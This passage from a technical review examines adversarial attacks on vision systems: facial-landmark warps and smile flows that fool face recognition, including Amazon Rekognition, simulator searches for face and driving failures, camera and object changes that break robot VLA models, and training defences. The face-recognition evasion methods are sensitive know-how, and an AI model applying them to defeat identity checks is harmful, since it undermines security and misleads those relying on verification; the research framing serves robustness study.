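In all these tests, the attacker knew the network's weights, and the network had to choose a name from a fixed list. *FACESEC*, by Tong, Chen and colleagues, calls this kind of task closed-set recognition, because everyone the system has to recognise also appears in its training data. Phones and border gates need an open-set system, which compares the embeddings of people it has never seen in training.

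A warp that fools a system that picks the closest name from a list may not fool a verification system. Suppose a warp lowers the similarity between a woman's photograph and her other pictures from 0.62 to 0.50. If the warped face has a similarity of 0.52 to somebody else on the list, the first system misidentifies her, but a verification system with a threshold of 0.4 still accepts her.

Deb and colleagues tested GFLM on verification. They ran 484,514 comparisons on LFW, a standard collection of faces from the web, with thresholds set for a 0.1% false match rate. They made the altered faces with FaceNet and tried them on four other systems, including two commercial ones. The table shows how often the altered photograph failed to match.

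| System | GFLM | PGD noise |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (used to build the attack) | 23.34% | 99.70% |
| SphereFace | 29.49% | 99.34% |
| ArcFace | 3.43% | 33.25% |
| Commercial system A | 8.89% | 18.74% |
| Commercial system B | 5.05% | 1.49% |

The fall from 99.96% to 23.34% is large, and Deb and colleagues conclude that modern face matchers are robust to such warps. I wouldn't put it so strongly.

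The noise attacks had an advantage. Deb and colleagues rewrote them to lower the similarity between two embeddings, but ran GFLM from its official code, which Dabouei and colleagues designed to change the name a system gives a face. Tong and colleagues found that open-set systems were more vulnerable than closed-set ones to noise and to altered accessories such as glasses. Verification is therefore not inherently harder to attack, and a warp search that lowered the similarity directly might do much better than 23%.

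The low figures could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Deb and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and they don't report how often unaltered photographs failed to match, so some of ArcFace's 3.43% may not be caused by the warp. They also give two thresholds for ArcFace, 0.36 in their illustrations and 0.28 in the experiments. Their example of a successful GFLM face scores 0.33, which is too low to match at 0.36 but high enough to match at 0.28.

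### Is it still the same person?

The shape of a face is part of what identifies its owner, so widening the nose and moving the eyes apart can make a portrait look like a different person, whereas a rotated photograph of a bus still shows the same bus. If the warped portrait no longer looks like the original person, a face recognition system is right to reject it.

Dabouei and colleagues' own argument makes this problem worse. They say the attack works because landmark positions, which it changes, carry highly discriminative information about identity. They also argue that the warped faces still look natural, but so does a stranger's face. GFLM keeps a nose shaped like a nose but doesn't limit its size or position, so nothing in the method guarantees that the person stays recognisable.

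Human judges could settle whether the warp preserves identity, but Dabouei and colleagues didn't use any. A good test would pair each warped portrait with a different photograph of the same person, because the original would be too easy to match by its hair, clothes and background. It would mix in unaltered pairs of the same person and pairs of strangers, and ask people whether each pair shows one person or two. If they answer "one person" as often for the warped pairs as for the unaltered pairs of the same person, the warp has preserved identity.

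Deb and colleagues instead report structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical pictures. GFLM faces averaged 0.82, compared with 0.95 for their own attack. They say that geometric warping can greatly distort a face, but SSIM is weak evidence for this because shifting a portrait by a few pixels also lowers the score, even though the face still looks like the same person.

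An evaluator could measure how far each facial landmark moves between real photographs of one person and let the attacker move it no further. Camera distance alone changes a face's proportions. In a selfie taken 30 centimetres from the tip of the nose, the eyes are about 33 centimetres from the camera, so the nose tip appears 10% larger relative to the eyes than it would from a great distance. From 150 centimetres, the difference is only 2%. A recogniser should therefore tolerate a nose that grows by about 8% between the two photographs.

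### Amora learns from smiles

Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Amora*, attack systems whose weights they don't know, using flow fields that imitate a smile. That is a sensible choice, because people remain themselves when they smile. The method has three stages:

1. An image generator produces 100 gradually smiling versions of each of 182 faces. Another program measures how the pixels move, and the attacker submits the smiling faces to the target system and keeps the flows that work.
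2. Principal component analysis, a method that summarises data by its main patterns of variation, finds patterns that combine a face with its successful flow.
3. For a new face, the attacker works out how much of each facial pattern it contains and mixes the matching flow patterns in the same proportions. The attacker can then strengthen or weaken the flow.

If W_x holds the facial patterns and W_f holds the flow patterns, the attacker finds the mixture α that brings W_x·α closest to the new face, then uses W_f·α as the flow for that face.

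The attack targeted the networks VGG16, which chose among 2,000 people, and ResNet50, which chose among 1,000. With the strongest flows, it succeeded on 61% of faces against VGG16 and 60% against ResNet50. If the pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks, such a flow moves a typical pixel by about 2.7 pixels.

The warps can account for only about 27 of the 61 points in the VGG16 figure. The attack already counted as successful on 34% of faces with the weakest flows, which on the same assumption move a typical pixel by less than a hundredth of a pixel. Shifts that small barely change a picture, so the network was probably wrong or unsure about those faces from the start. While collecting flows, Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the network's confidence fell below 60%, even when it named the right person. For ResNet50, the weakest flows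 succeeded on only 2% of faces, so the warps account for nearly all of its 60%, though moderate flows fooled it on only 16%.

Wang and colleagues also report that about 90% of the warped faces that fooled one network fooled the other too. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the weakest flows, which fooled one network on 34% of faces and the other on 2%. The 90% figure may apply mainly to strong flows.

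As with GFLM, verification held up better. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the share of genuine pairs that ResNet50 accepted fell from 93.38% to 90.43% with moderate flows and to 64.49% with the strongest. For VGG16, the strongest flows lowered the share from 94.69% to 82.66%. Wang and colleagues also used SSIM rather than human judges to check how closely the warped faces resembled the originals. Random flows fooled VGG16 as well, and Amora outperformed them only among pictures that stayed close to the original.

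### RAF needs only a few tries

Amora's first stage submits thousands of pictures to the target, but the attack in *RAF* (Kasichainula, Mansourifar and Shi, 2022) needs only a handful. It uses ready-made warps that raise the eyebrows, add a smile or stretch the nose. The attacker applies one warp, submits the picture and checks the name the system returns. If the name is still right, the attacker applies another warp on top of the first, usually stopping after three tries.

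One of their targets was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that can name celebrities in photographs. In one example, it still recognised a face after a slight smile or slightly raised eyebrows (strength 0.1), but not at strength 0.2. Stretching the nose defeated it at 0.1. Nose stretching was also the most effective way to evade recognition overall, which agrees with Dabouei and colleagues' results by facial region.

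The counts are hard to convert into success rates. On a set of 101 celebrity faces, Kasichainula and colleagues report 68 evasions of Rekognition by nose stretching, but they count warped pictures, and several may come from the same face. For two larger collections, they report 184 and 147 evasions without saying how many faces they tried. The Rekognition counts for smiles and raised eyebrows on those two collections are the same for evasion and impersonation (47 and 16 on one, 24 and 4 on the other), which looks like a copying error.

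The definition of success also varies. An evasion required confidence to fall below 1% for ResNet50 on one of the larger collections, but only to between 50% and 94.99% for the other networks on the celebrity set. The networks' totals are therefore weak evidence of which is more robust.

| | GFLM | Amora | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | the network's weights | thousands of queries beforehand | usually up to three queries per face |
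| Targets | a FaceNet classifier | VGG16 and ResNet50 classifiers | Rekognition and three networks |
| Main result | 99.96% | up to 61% and 60% | counts without clear totals |
| Limit on the warp | none | adjustable strength | adjustable strength |
| Human test of identity | none | none | none |

RAF shows that simple warps made a commercial Amazon service miss or misname some celebrities in 2022. Amazon may have changed the service since then, and naming celebrities is a different task from checking whether a traveller matches a passport.

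### Warps against newer systems

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on deliberate warps. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) includes an elastic warp among its attacks on software that disguises faces in video. The researchers had first trained the software's ArcFace component on adversarial examples and distortions. At a threshold that allows 0.1% false matches, the warp scored 0.0387, compared with 0.3059 for ℓ∞ noise and 0.5558 for the strongest noise attack. If these scores are success rates, the warp had little effect, but because of the earlier training, the result doesn't show how an ordinary recogniser would perform.

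The 5% and 9% that Deb and colleagues reported in 2023 are still the more relevant figures for current commercial systems, although nobody designed the warps to attack verification.

### Turned heads

There is much more evidence on real photographs of turned heads. *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization* (2025) describes CFP, a public benchmark with ten frontal and four profile pictures of each of 500 people. Testers can compare accuracy on its 7,000 frontal-to-profile pairs and 7,000 frontal-to-frontal pairs to see how much it drops when one head is turned.

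NIST runs larger tests on photographs that developers can't see. In February 2023 it added a category that compares border photographs with visa portraits in which the head is turned by at least 45 degrees. According to Biometric Update's *Paravision takes top spot in accuracy matching to NIST's new high-angle dataset* (2023), the best algorithm that June had a false non-match rate of 0.0025 at a false match rate of 0.000001. The article prints both numbers as percentages, but NIST usually sets the false match rate at one in a million, so the false non-match rate was probably 0.25%, or one missed match in 400. The winning company said that accuracy dropped steeply after the top five algorithms.

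NIST was still testing face recognition on turned heads in 2026. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports more than 350 algorithms in the overall evaluation. One developer's new algorithm came fourth on police mugshots but 14th on turned heads. Another, in Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026), ranked 178th on ordinary visa photographs and 181st on turned heads. Rankings don't measure how many errors an algorithm makes, but these show that good performance on frontal faces doesn't always carry over fully to turned ones.

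The best systems evidently cope well with a 45-degree turn of the head, which alignment can't undo. But this result measures ordinary error, since nobody chose the visa portraits to fool the algorithms. It also doesn't show how well the systems handle warps, which change the head's proportions but leave it facing forwards.

The difference also affects defences. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, tested software that checks portraits for defects such as a non-frontal pose, and all the algorithms had some success. A passport office can use such software to reject a portrait with a turned head and ask for another. A pose check would not catch a frontal portrait with a slightly stretched nose. Comparing the submitted portrait with one taken on the spot would be a better safeguard, because a warp strong enough to prevent a later match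 should usually prevent this one too.

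## Searching a simulator for failures

With a simulated head, a tester can turn the head five degrees further, which isn't possible with a photograph, and see whether a face recognition system still works. The tester can also change the lighting or the length of the nose. A program can make these changes automatically to search for settings under which the system fails.

Such a search uses the simulator to test a vision model, changing the scene while the model's weights stay fixed. If the simulator draws noses badly, the tester may blame the model for a flaw in the simulator, so the value of the results depends on how well simulated scenes represent real ones.

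Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, write the search as

choose ρ in C to maximise E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from q(x, y | ρ)

Here ρ is the list of simulator parameters and C is the set of values the search may use. The simulator q turns ρ into an image x with a correct label y, and L is the loss of the network f. E averages the loss over the many images one setting can produce. If the tester fixes a head at 60 degrees and lets the lighting vary randomly, and three renderings give losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0, the estimated loss for that setting is 1.2. In practice, Ruiz and colleagues' search stops as soon as a rendering's loss passes the threshold for a wrong answer, instead of looking for the maximum.

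### Searching without a gradient

Computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the scene requires a derivative for every step of the simulation. Ordinary renderers don't provide derivatives, and a driving simulator adds traffic, physics and collisions, which would need them too. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2018) therefore treats the simulator as a black box that accepts parameters and returns results without derivatives. Alcorn and colleagues' method, which estimates the gradient by nudging each parameter up and down, would take 124 renderings per step with 62 parameters.

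Ruiz and colleagues use a policy gradient instead. Their "policy" π is a probability distribution from which the search draws simulator settings, and the search adjusts the distribution rather than a single setting. If R(ρ) is the reward for a setting, the average reward is

J = ∫ π(ρ) R(ρ) dρ

The search can change only π, so the derivative applies only to π:

∇J = ∫ ∇π(ρ) R(ρ) dρ = E[R(ρ) · ∇log π(ρ)]

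The second step uses ∇π = π · ∇log π. The formula needs the reward's value but not its slope, so it works with any simulator and any network.

For a bell curve with centre μ and variance σ², the derivative of log π with respect to the centre is (ρ − μ)/σ². Suppose the search is adjusting the head's yaw, with the centre at 0.20 and a variance of 0.05, the value that Ruiz and colleagues used. It draws yaws of 0.40 and 0.00, which earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. To reduce noise, the method subtracts a baseline, here the average of 0.5, which leaves +0.1 and −0.1. The estimated gradient is

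½ × [0.1 × (0.20/0.05) + (−0.1) × (−0.20/0.05)] = 0.4

With a step size of 0.1, the centre moves to 0.24, towards the more harmful yaw. (The paper defines the reward as the negative of the loss, which would lead the search towards easy faces. That must be a slip, since the search found difficult ones.)

### Sixty numbers for the face, two for the pose

The simulator in this study is FLAME, a model of the human head built from 3,800 three-dimensional scans. Shape parameters control the form of the head, and other parameters control the expression, jaw, neck and eyes. A separate model supplies the skin texture, and PyTorch3D renders the result.

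Each test renders the same simulated person twice, once from the front and once from another angle. The network passes if the similarity between the two images reaches its threshold, which is 0.298 for the main network, a ResNet-50 trained with the ArcFace method. Since both images always show the same person, the test measures only false non-matches, and a network that matched every pair would score 100%.

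In the larger experiment, the search controlled 62 numbers: 30 shape parameters, 30 texture parameters, yaw up to 90 degrees either way and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. Ruiz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them. Uniform sampling draws each number evenly from its range, while Gaussian sampling draws it from a wide bell curve. Random optimisation searches with random steps, and the fourth method searches with a policy gradient.

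| Network | Uniform sampling | Gaussian sampling | Random optimisation | Policy-gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93% | 49% |
| CosFace, ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 86% | 57% |
| ArcFace, SE-ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 73% | 34% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 100% | 99.8% | 96% | 58% |

All four networks had scored between 98.85% and 99.1% on the real photographs in LFW.

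Of the 62 numbers, 60 determine who the person is and only two determine the pose. A success therefore means that the search found one person FLAME can draw whom the network doesn't recognise from two angles. This isn't an attack on a given person, who can turn away from a camera but can't change the shape of his skull. The warps in the previous section start from a particular person's photograph, so they are much closer to a real attack.

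The search is more useful to a developer, who wants to know which people the system serves badly. Ruiz and colleagues report that the faces that fooled the network often had long noses, tucked jaws, very pale or very dark skin, or differences between the left and right sides. Some of these features are hard to see from the front, so a person might also struggle to match the two views, though Ruiz and colleagues didn't test this.

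The limits may also allow unrealistic faces. Each shape and texture parameter can vary by up to two standard deviations from the average, which is ordinary for a single parameter. But if the 60 parameters vary independently among real people, the sum of their squares (in standard deviations) should be about 60, give or take 11. A face with all 60 at their limits would have a total of 240, and practically nobody looks like that. Limiting the total as well would exclude such faces.

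### How much better than guessing?

The drop from 99.9% to 49% is between two different measures. Under uniform sampling, the network matched 999 of 1,000 random pairs. Under the search, 49 of 100 runs, each with up to 200 iterations, found no failure.

If one random pair in 1,000 fails, 200 random draws find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Random testing with 200 tries per run would therefore have lowered "accuracy" to about 82%. That is a fairer baseline for the search's 49%, and the search still has a clear advantage.

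Ruiz and colleagues also report that the search found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, or one in 247, while uniform sampling found one failure in 1,000 draws. They call the search 400% more efficient, although four times the rate is 300% more. The larger problem is that the rate for uniform sampling is based on a single failure. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180, a range that includes the search's rate.

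An iteration may also involve more than one test, because the algorithm draws and renders K settings each time and the paper doesn't give a value for K. If K was 1, the search was four times as efficient per test as random sampling. If K was 4, the two were equally efficient, and if K was 10, random sampling was more than twice as efficient.

The search compares even less well with Gaussian sampling. On the main network, Gaussian sampling produced about seven failures in 1,000 draws, a higher rate than the search achieved even if K is 1. At that rate, 200 draws would find a failure about 76% of the time, compared with 51% for the search. Assuming that unsuccessful runs used all 200 iterations, Gaussian sampling had the higher rate on three of the four networks. It did benefit from producing more extreme faces than uniform sampling. Its standard deviation was half of each parameter's range,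 so if the bell curve was centred, about a third of the values fell outside the range. The faces would have been more extreme whether the program clipped these values to the limit or used them unchanged.

The best evidence for the policy gradient is that it found more failures than random optimisation, which found only seven on the main network, also in 100 runs. That comparison would be more convincing if the paper reported how many renderings each method used. A gradient search would also have been a natural comparison, because PyTorch3D can compute gradients through its renderings.

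An earlier experiment shows how much the search limits the results. Ruiz and colleagues fixed the second view at full profile and searched over only 15 shape and 15 texture parameters. The search found a failure in 64 of 100 runs on the main network. The 62-parameter version includes all of those faces and poses and many more, so the network must have at least as many weaknesses there, yet the search found one in only 51 runs. According to the paper's supplement, unsuccessful runs mostly got stuck at the edges of the permitted range.

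### Mapping a region of failures

A developer can do more with a range of settings that cause failures than with a single face. Ruiz and colleagues map such ranges with a flooding algorithm, which works like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program:

1. Start from a setting that makes the network fail, and lay a grid over the parameter space around it.
2. Put the neighbouring grid points on a list. With n parameters, each point has 2n neighbours, one step up and one step down in each parameter.
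3. Take a point from the list, render it and test the network.
4. If the network fails, add the point to the region and put its untested neighbours on the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty.

Here is an example with two parameters and invented similarities. Any value below 0.298 is a failure.

| | Texture −1 | Texture 0 | Texture 1 | Texture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 2 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
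| Shape 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Shape 0 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Starting from the top left, the algorithm finds the failures at 0.29 and 0.28 next to it, then stops at 0.33, 0.32 and 0.34. It maps a failure region of three points by testing six of the twelve grid points. It misses the failure in the bottom right corner because no chain of failures connects that point to the start. It also does not test points between those on the grid.

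Flooding is practical only for a few parameters. A grid of 62 parameters with ten values each would have 10⁶² points. Ruiz and colleagues varied only the first shape parameter and the first texture parameter, comparing a frontal face with a profile whose jaw was open. They found a connected region of failures for the ArcFace ResNet-50 and none for the other three networks.

They take this as evidence that such failures form regions rather than isolated points. The evidence is thin because it comes from one network and two parameters. A network with no such region on this small map is also not necessarily safe. MobileNet's similarity stayed far above the threshold everywhere on the map, but the 62-parameter search made it fail in 42 of 100 runs.

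### Do simulated weaknesses exist in reality?

Ruiz and colleagues deliberately created a weakness to test whether FLAME can reveal one that comes from real data. They trained one network on about 491,000 real photographs from CASIA-WebFace. They trained a second on the 440,000 that remained after they removed photographs of heads turned more than about 45 degrees to one side, and a third on the 449,000 that remained when they instead removed those turned to the opposite side.

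They then showed all three networks simulated faces. For each of 25 people, they compared a frontal view with views turned by various amounts. The table shows how far the average similarity fell below that of the fully trained network.

| Photographs missing from training | Full profile, negative side | Frontal | Full profile, positive side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
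| Positive side | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Each network did worst on the side missing from its training data, so the simulated faces revealed a weakness caused by a gap in the real training photographs. The network that lacked the negative side also lost 0.10 on the side it had seen, which makes its result less clear. With only one network of each kind, chance differences between training runs may explain that loss.

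The experiment tested whether the simulator could confirm a weakness the researchers already knew about. They varied yaw in a fixed sweep instead of using the search. They also didn't test the weakened networks on real profile photographs, although it would be surprising if those networks did well. Most importantly, the experiment concerns pose, while nearly all the parameters in the main search concern shape and texture, so it doesn't show that real people with tucked jaws cause the same trouble as simulated ones.

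In their supplement, Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that checking simulated failures against real data is the most challenging part of this research. They chose pose because software can measure it in photographs and because an angle means the same thing in simulation and in photographs. Finding a real face that closely matches a simulated one is almost impossible, but a tester could collect photographs of people who share one recurring feature, such as a long nose, and check whether the network rejects them more often than others.

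Theory offers little help here. The paper cites a known bound:

real error < simulated error + d₁ + difference in labelling

The term d₁ measures how much the two sources' image distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 2. Rendered faces are easy to tell from photographs, so d₁ is probably close to 2, and the bound allows any error rate. The bound also applies only to average error, so it wouldn't show whether a particular simulated failure would also occur on photographs.

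### From a simulated crossing to a real one

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a real self-driving car to make the comparison that is missing for faces. They scanned a test site in California and built a detailed digital copy of it. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Three parameters set when the pedestrian starts to cross, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate.

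A program drew values for the three parameters, simulated each case and scored how clearly the car met a safety rule. Fremont and colleagues then repeated selected cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track.

An unsafe result on the track was thus about nine times as likely after an unsafe result in simulation as after a safe one. The simulator is a good way to choose which expensive track tests to run, but it doesn't replace them. More than a third of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were safe on the track, and about one in 15 of those that were safe in simulation turned out to be unsafe. The number of tests may be small, since 5 of 8 and 14 of 15 would give exactly these percentages.

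The study varies times and distances, so it doesn't show how well failures caused by a change of viewpoint carry over to reality. It also tests the whole car, so a collision may mean that the car didn't detect the pedestrian, or that it did but wrongly predicted that the hesitation would last.

### Detectors and drivers

Hamdi and colleagues search over camera pose, and their method can test either a vision system alone or a complete driving system. They applied it to the object detector YOLOv3, a self-driving agent and a racing drone. They tested YOLOv3 on rendered pictures of 12 kinds of object, such as buses and chairs. The search controlled eight parameters of the scene, including the camera's viewpoint and the lighting. For the self-driving agent and the drone, the search changed features of the simulated environment, such as the weather or the shape of the road.

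The detector's score measures perception, because nothing happens after it has named the object. The drivers receive a reward r at every moment, and the score for the whole trip is

Q = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Hamdi and colleagues count a trip as a failure if its score, Q, is at or below a chosen limit. A trip can still score well after a brief perception error, and a car can steer badly even when its perception is correct.

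Like ViewFool, the method searches for a distribution of harmful settings. It draws many settings at random, keeps those with the lowest scores, and trains a generator to produce more like them. A second network is trained to distinguish the generator's settings from the kept ones, which pushes the generator to imitate the kept settings more closely. Hamdi and colleagues report that the resulting settings consistently fooled all three systems.

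The generator learns from failures that random sampling has already found, so this approach works best when failures are common. If only one setting in 1,000 fails, as with the simulated faces under uniform sampling, 10,000 renderings provide about ten examples to learn from.

### Turning the objects a robot has to grasp

Newer robots use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into the robot's next movement. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

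In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) searched for the object orientation that causes the most failures. In each of 50 rounds, the method draws ten orientations from a normal distribution, runs the robot on each, and moves the distribution towards the most harmful ones. It uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that also adjusts the distribution's width and tilt, whereas Ruiz and colleagues kept the width fixed. The table gives average failure rates over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

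| Model | Normal orientation | Random orientation | Orientation found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% | 88.0% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% |

Liu and colleagues also searched over lighting and over the position of a picture on the table. Rotation caused more failures than either in all four models. For π0.5, changing the lighting raised the failure rate to 12%, and moving the picture raised it to 46%.

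The failures of π0.5 were concentrated in particular orientations. On tasks that test spatial relations, it failed 98% of the time in the orientations the search had found. When Liu and colleagues made the cloud of orientations ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random orientations. However, the search tried up to 500 orientations, while the random column reflects orientations that were not selected for failure. Comparing the search's result with the worst of 500 random orientations would have better measured how much the evolutionary search added.

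To guide the search, Liu and colleagues compare the robot's movements with those it makes in the undisturbed scene:

score = −Σ cos(A_clean, A_changed) + λ · (1 if the task fails, otherwise 0)

A is a list of seven numbers that describe the hand's movement, rotation and grip. The cosine is 1 if the robot moves as before and lower if it moves differently. This term helps the search before any orientation has caused a failure, but a different movement isn't necessarily a mistake. If somebody turns a mug by 90 degrees, the correct grip turns too, much as the correct answer changes when an attacker rotates a picture for a pose estimator. Liu and colleagues note that a robot can often complete a task in several ways, so they add a large reward λ for failure. The sum of cosines over N steps lies between −N and N, so any λ above 2N ranks every failed attempt above every successful one.

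Even an actual failure doesn't prove that the model misjudged the scene. Liu and colleagues allow every possible orientation to include accidents such as a knocked-over cup, but a cup lying on its side or upside down may be harder to pick up. They also tested the three kinds of change on a real robot arm and describe failures and jerky movements, but the main text gives no failure rates.

### Moving the camera in a fixed test

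*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does move the camera, but it uses a fixed set of 10,030 altered tasks that anybody can run instead of a search. Some tasks place the camera up to twice as far away, move it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turn it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. Others change the arm's starting position, the lighting, the background, the instruction, the position of objects or the image quality. The table gives success rates, so lower numbers are worse here.

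| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which fits a 2-degree turn but not a camera moved 75 degrees around the table. Their published collection is somewhat harder than the one used for the results tabulated here, because they removed tasks that all or most models had solved. With a moved camera, OpenVLA-OFT scores 56.4% on the published collection instead of 59.7%.

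Like an average over random rotations, the success rate on a fixed collection is a poor measure of the worst case. A search gives a better estimate, but different searches find different failures, so the results are harder to compare between laboratories. Eva-VLA searches over orientations but keeps the camera still, so neither study measures the worst camera position. Vantage, the method described in *Viewpoint-Agnostic Manipulation Policies with Strategic Vantage Selection* (2025), comes closer because it searches over camera viewpoints in simulation, but it does so to choose views for further training of a robot.

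Developers can also train for a fixed collection. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations and raised its success rate with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so the result shows that the model can handle views close to those it was trained on, but not how it would do from a new direction.

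Results from 2026 vary widely on the same camera tests:

- *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% for a model that describes movements relative to what it currently sees instead of relative to the room.
- *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports 16.8% for a policy trained on one viewpoint and 87.2% after training on pairs of pictures that show the same moment from two viewpoints.
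- *ΔWAM* (2026), published in October, reports 87.8% over all seven kinds of change but only 60.9% with a moved camera, about 15 points below the best competing model.

The models were trained differently, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that a model with a high overall score can still be vulnerable to camera movement.

### Did the robot misjudge the scene?

The policy trained on one viewpoint in *Cross-View Action Consistency* failed most often when the camera moved straight back. It succeeded on 1.1% of those tasks, compared with 13.2% when the camera moved around the scene and 45.7% when it turned on the spot. Moving straight back reveals few new surfaces and mainly makes everything look smaller. The policy may therefore have recognised the objects but still moved the arm to the wrong place, because it had learned to match movements to positions in the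 image. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* gives a similar explanation for why camera changes do so much harm.

Other tests by Fei and colleagues support this. Several models coped well when extra objects appeared on the table but did much worse when the target object moved. When the instruction named a different object, the models usually still went for the original one. A robot that repeats a memorised movement can score well on the unchanged tasks without relying much on what it sees.

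Some robustness to camera movement comes from having a second camera. In LIBERO-Plus, only the outside camera moves, and OpenVLA-OFT's score fell from 59.7% to 16.8% without its wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, three models still completed 43.0% to 67.3% of tasks using the wrist camera. A model may score well on the camera tests partly because it relies on the wrist camera, which the tests leave unchanged. *WARP-VLA* (2026) moves the wrist camera instead, using a fixed grid of seven directions and two tilts at each of three levels of difficulty. Performance dropped substantially there too, even for models designed to account for geometry.

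*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) traces the remaining failures of its camera-tolerant model to three main causes: objects at the edge of the picture, the arm blocking the view, and movements beyond the arm's reach. The last of these has nothing to do with vision, so a better vision model wouldn't fix it, though one might help when an object is partly out of view.

These causes are harder to separate in a VLA model because it outputs only movements, whereas the landing system described earlier outputs the runway's corners before it estimates a position. A tester could run the same scenes with a controller that receives the exact position of every object from the simulator. If that controller also fails, the change has made the task itself harder. If it succeeds where the VLA model fails, the model either misjudged the scene or chose the wrong movement. Training a small network to read the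 object's position from the model's internal values could help tell which.

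## Training and proofs against coordinate changes

One remedy for a network that fails on rotated pictures is to train it on them. How well this works depends on which rotations the training includes.

### Augmentation, worst-of-10 and voting

Engstrom and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the training rotations. Random augmentation gives each training picture one random rotation and shift from the range the attacker may use. Worst-of-10 training draws ten, computes the loss on each, and trains only on the copy with the highest loss:

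choose the weights W to minimise the average over training pictures of max over i = 1, …, 10 of L(f_W(T(x; θᵢ)), y)

They also tested a defence for networks that are already trained. The program makes several copies of each picture, rotates and shifts each copy at random by up to 15 degrees and 5% of the picture's size, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with and without this vote. The attack is the grid search over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels.

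| Training | No attack | Grid attack | No attack, with vote | Grid attack, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.96% | 31.42% | 73.19% | 40.21% |
| Random augmentation | 65.96% | 32.90% | 72.44% | 44.46% |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 52.76% | 74.92% | 56.45% |

Augmentation lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points and raised accuracy under attack by only 1.5. Worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under attack by 21 points without reducing accuracy on unaltered photographs. The ten-point loss is puzzling because worst-of-10 training also uses almost entirely transformed pictures. Differences in how the two networks were trained may partly explain the loss, so it is weak evidence that augmentation always harms accuracy on upright pictures.

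On smaller pictures, augmentation produced most of the improvement. It raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid attack from 2.80% to 58.90%, and worst-of-10 training raised it to 69.17%. Widening the training range to 40 degrees and 4 pixels, beyond what the attacker could use, and adding the vote raised it to 81.52%. The same combination reached 98.47% on MNIST. The wider range didn't help on ImageNet.

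Voting works when the harmful angles are scattered. If an attacker finds a bad angle but the network is right on 70% of the nearby ones, a majority of 11 random copies will be right about 92% of the time. If the network is right on only 40%, that falls to about 25%. Voting can therefore weaken a network that is mostly wrong, and it lowered the standard MNIST network's accuracy under attack from 26.02% to 18.80%. It also cut the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 92.62% to 80.37%, because that network had not learned to handle the rotations that voting introduced.

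Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as standard training because each picture needs ten forward passes (to compute the losses) and one backward pass (to update the weights) instead of one of each. By the same count, training on the worst of all 775 grid points would take nearly 400 times as long. Voting adds no training time but multiplies the computation for every picture the system later receives.

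The protection depends partly on how the software fills the gaps that a rotation leaves. An augmented CIFAR-10 network trained with black gaps scored 59.87% against the grid attack when the gaps were black and 40.55% when the program filled them by mirroring the picture. Training on both kinds of gap gave 56.95% with black gaps and 52.60% with mirrored ones. An attacker who submits a file can choose the filling, so a developer should vary it during training.

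The newer consistency training of Jiao and colleagues, described earlier, produced small average gains but lowered scores on unaltered photographs by up to 0.30 points.

### Training on harmful viewpoints

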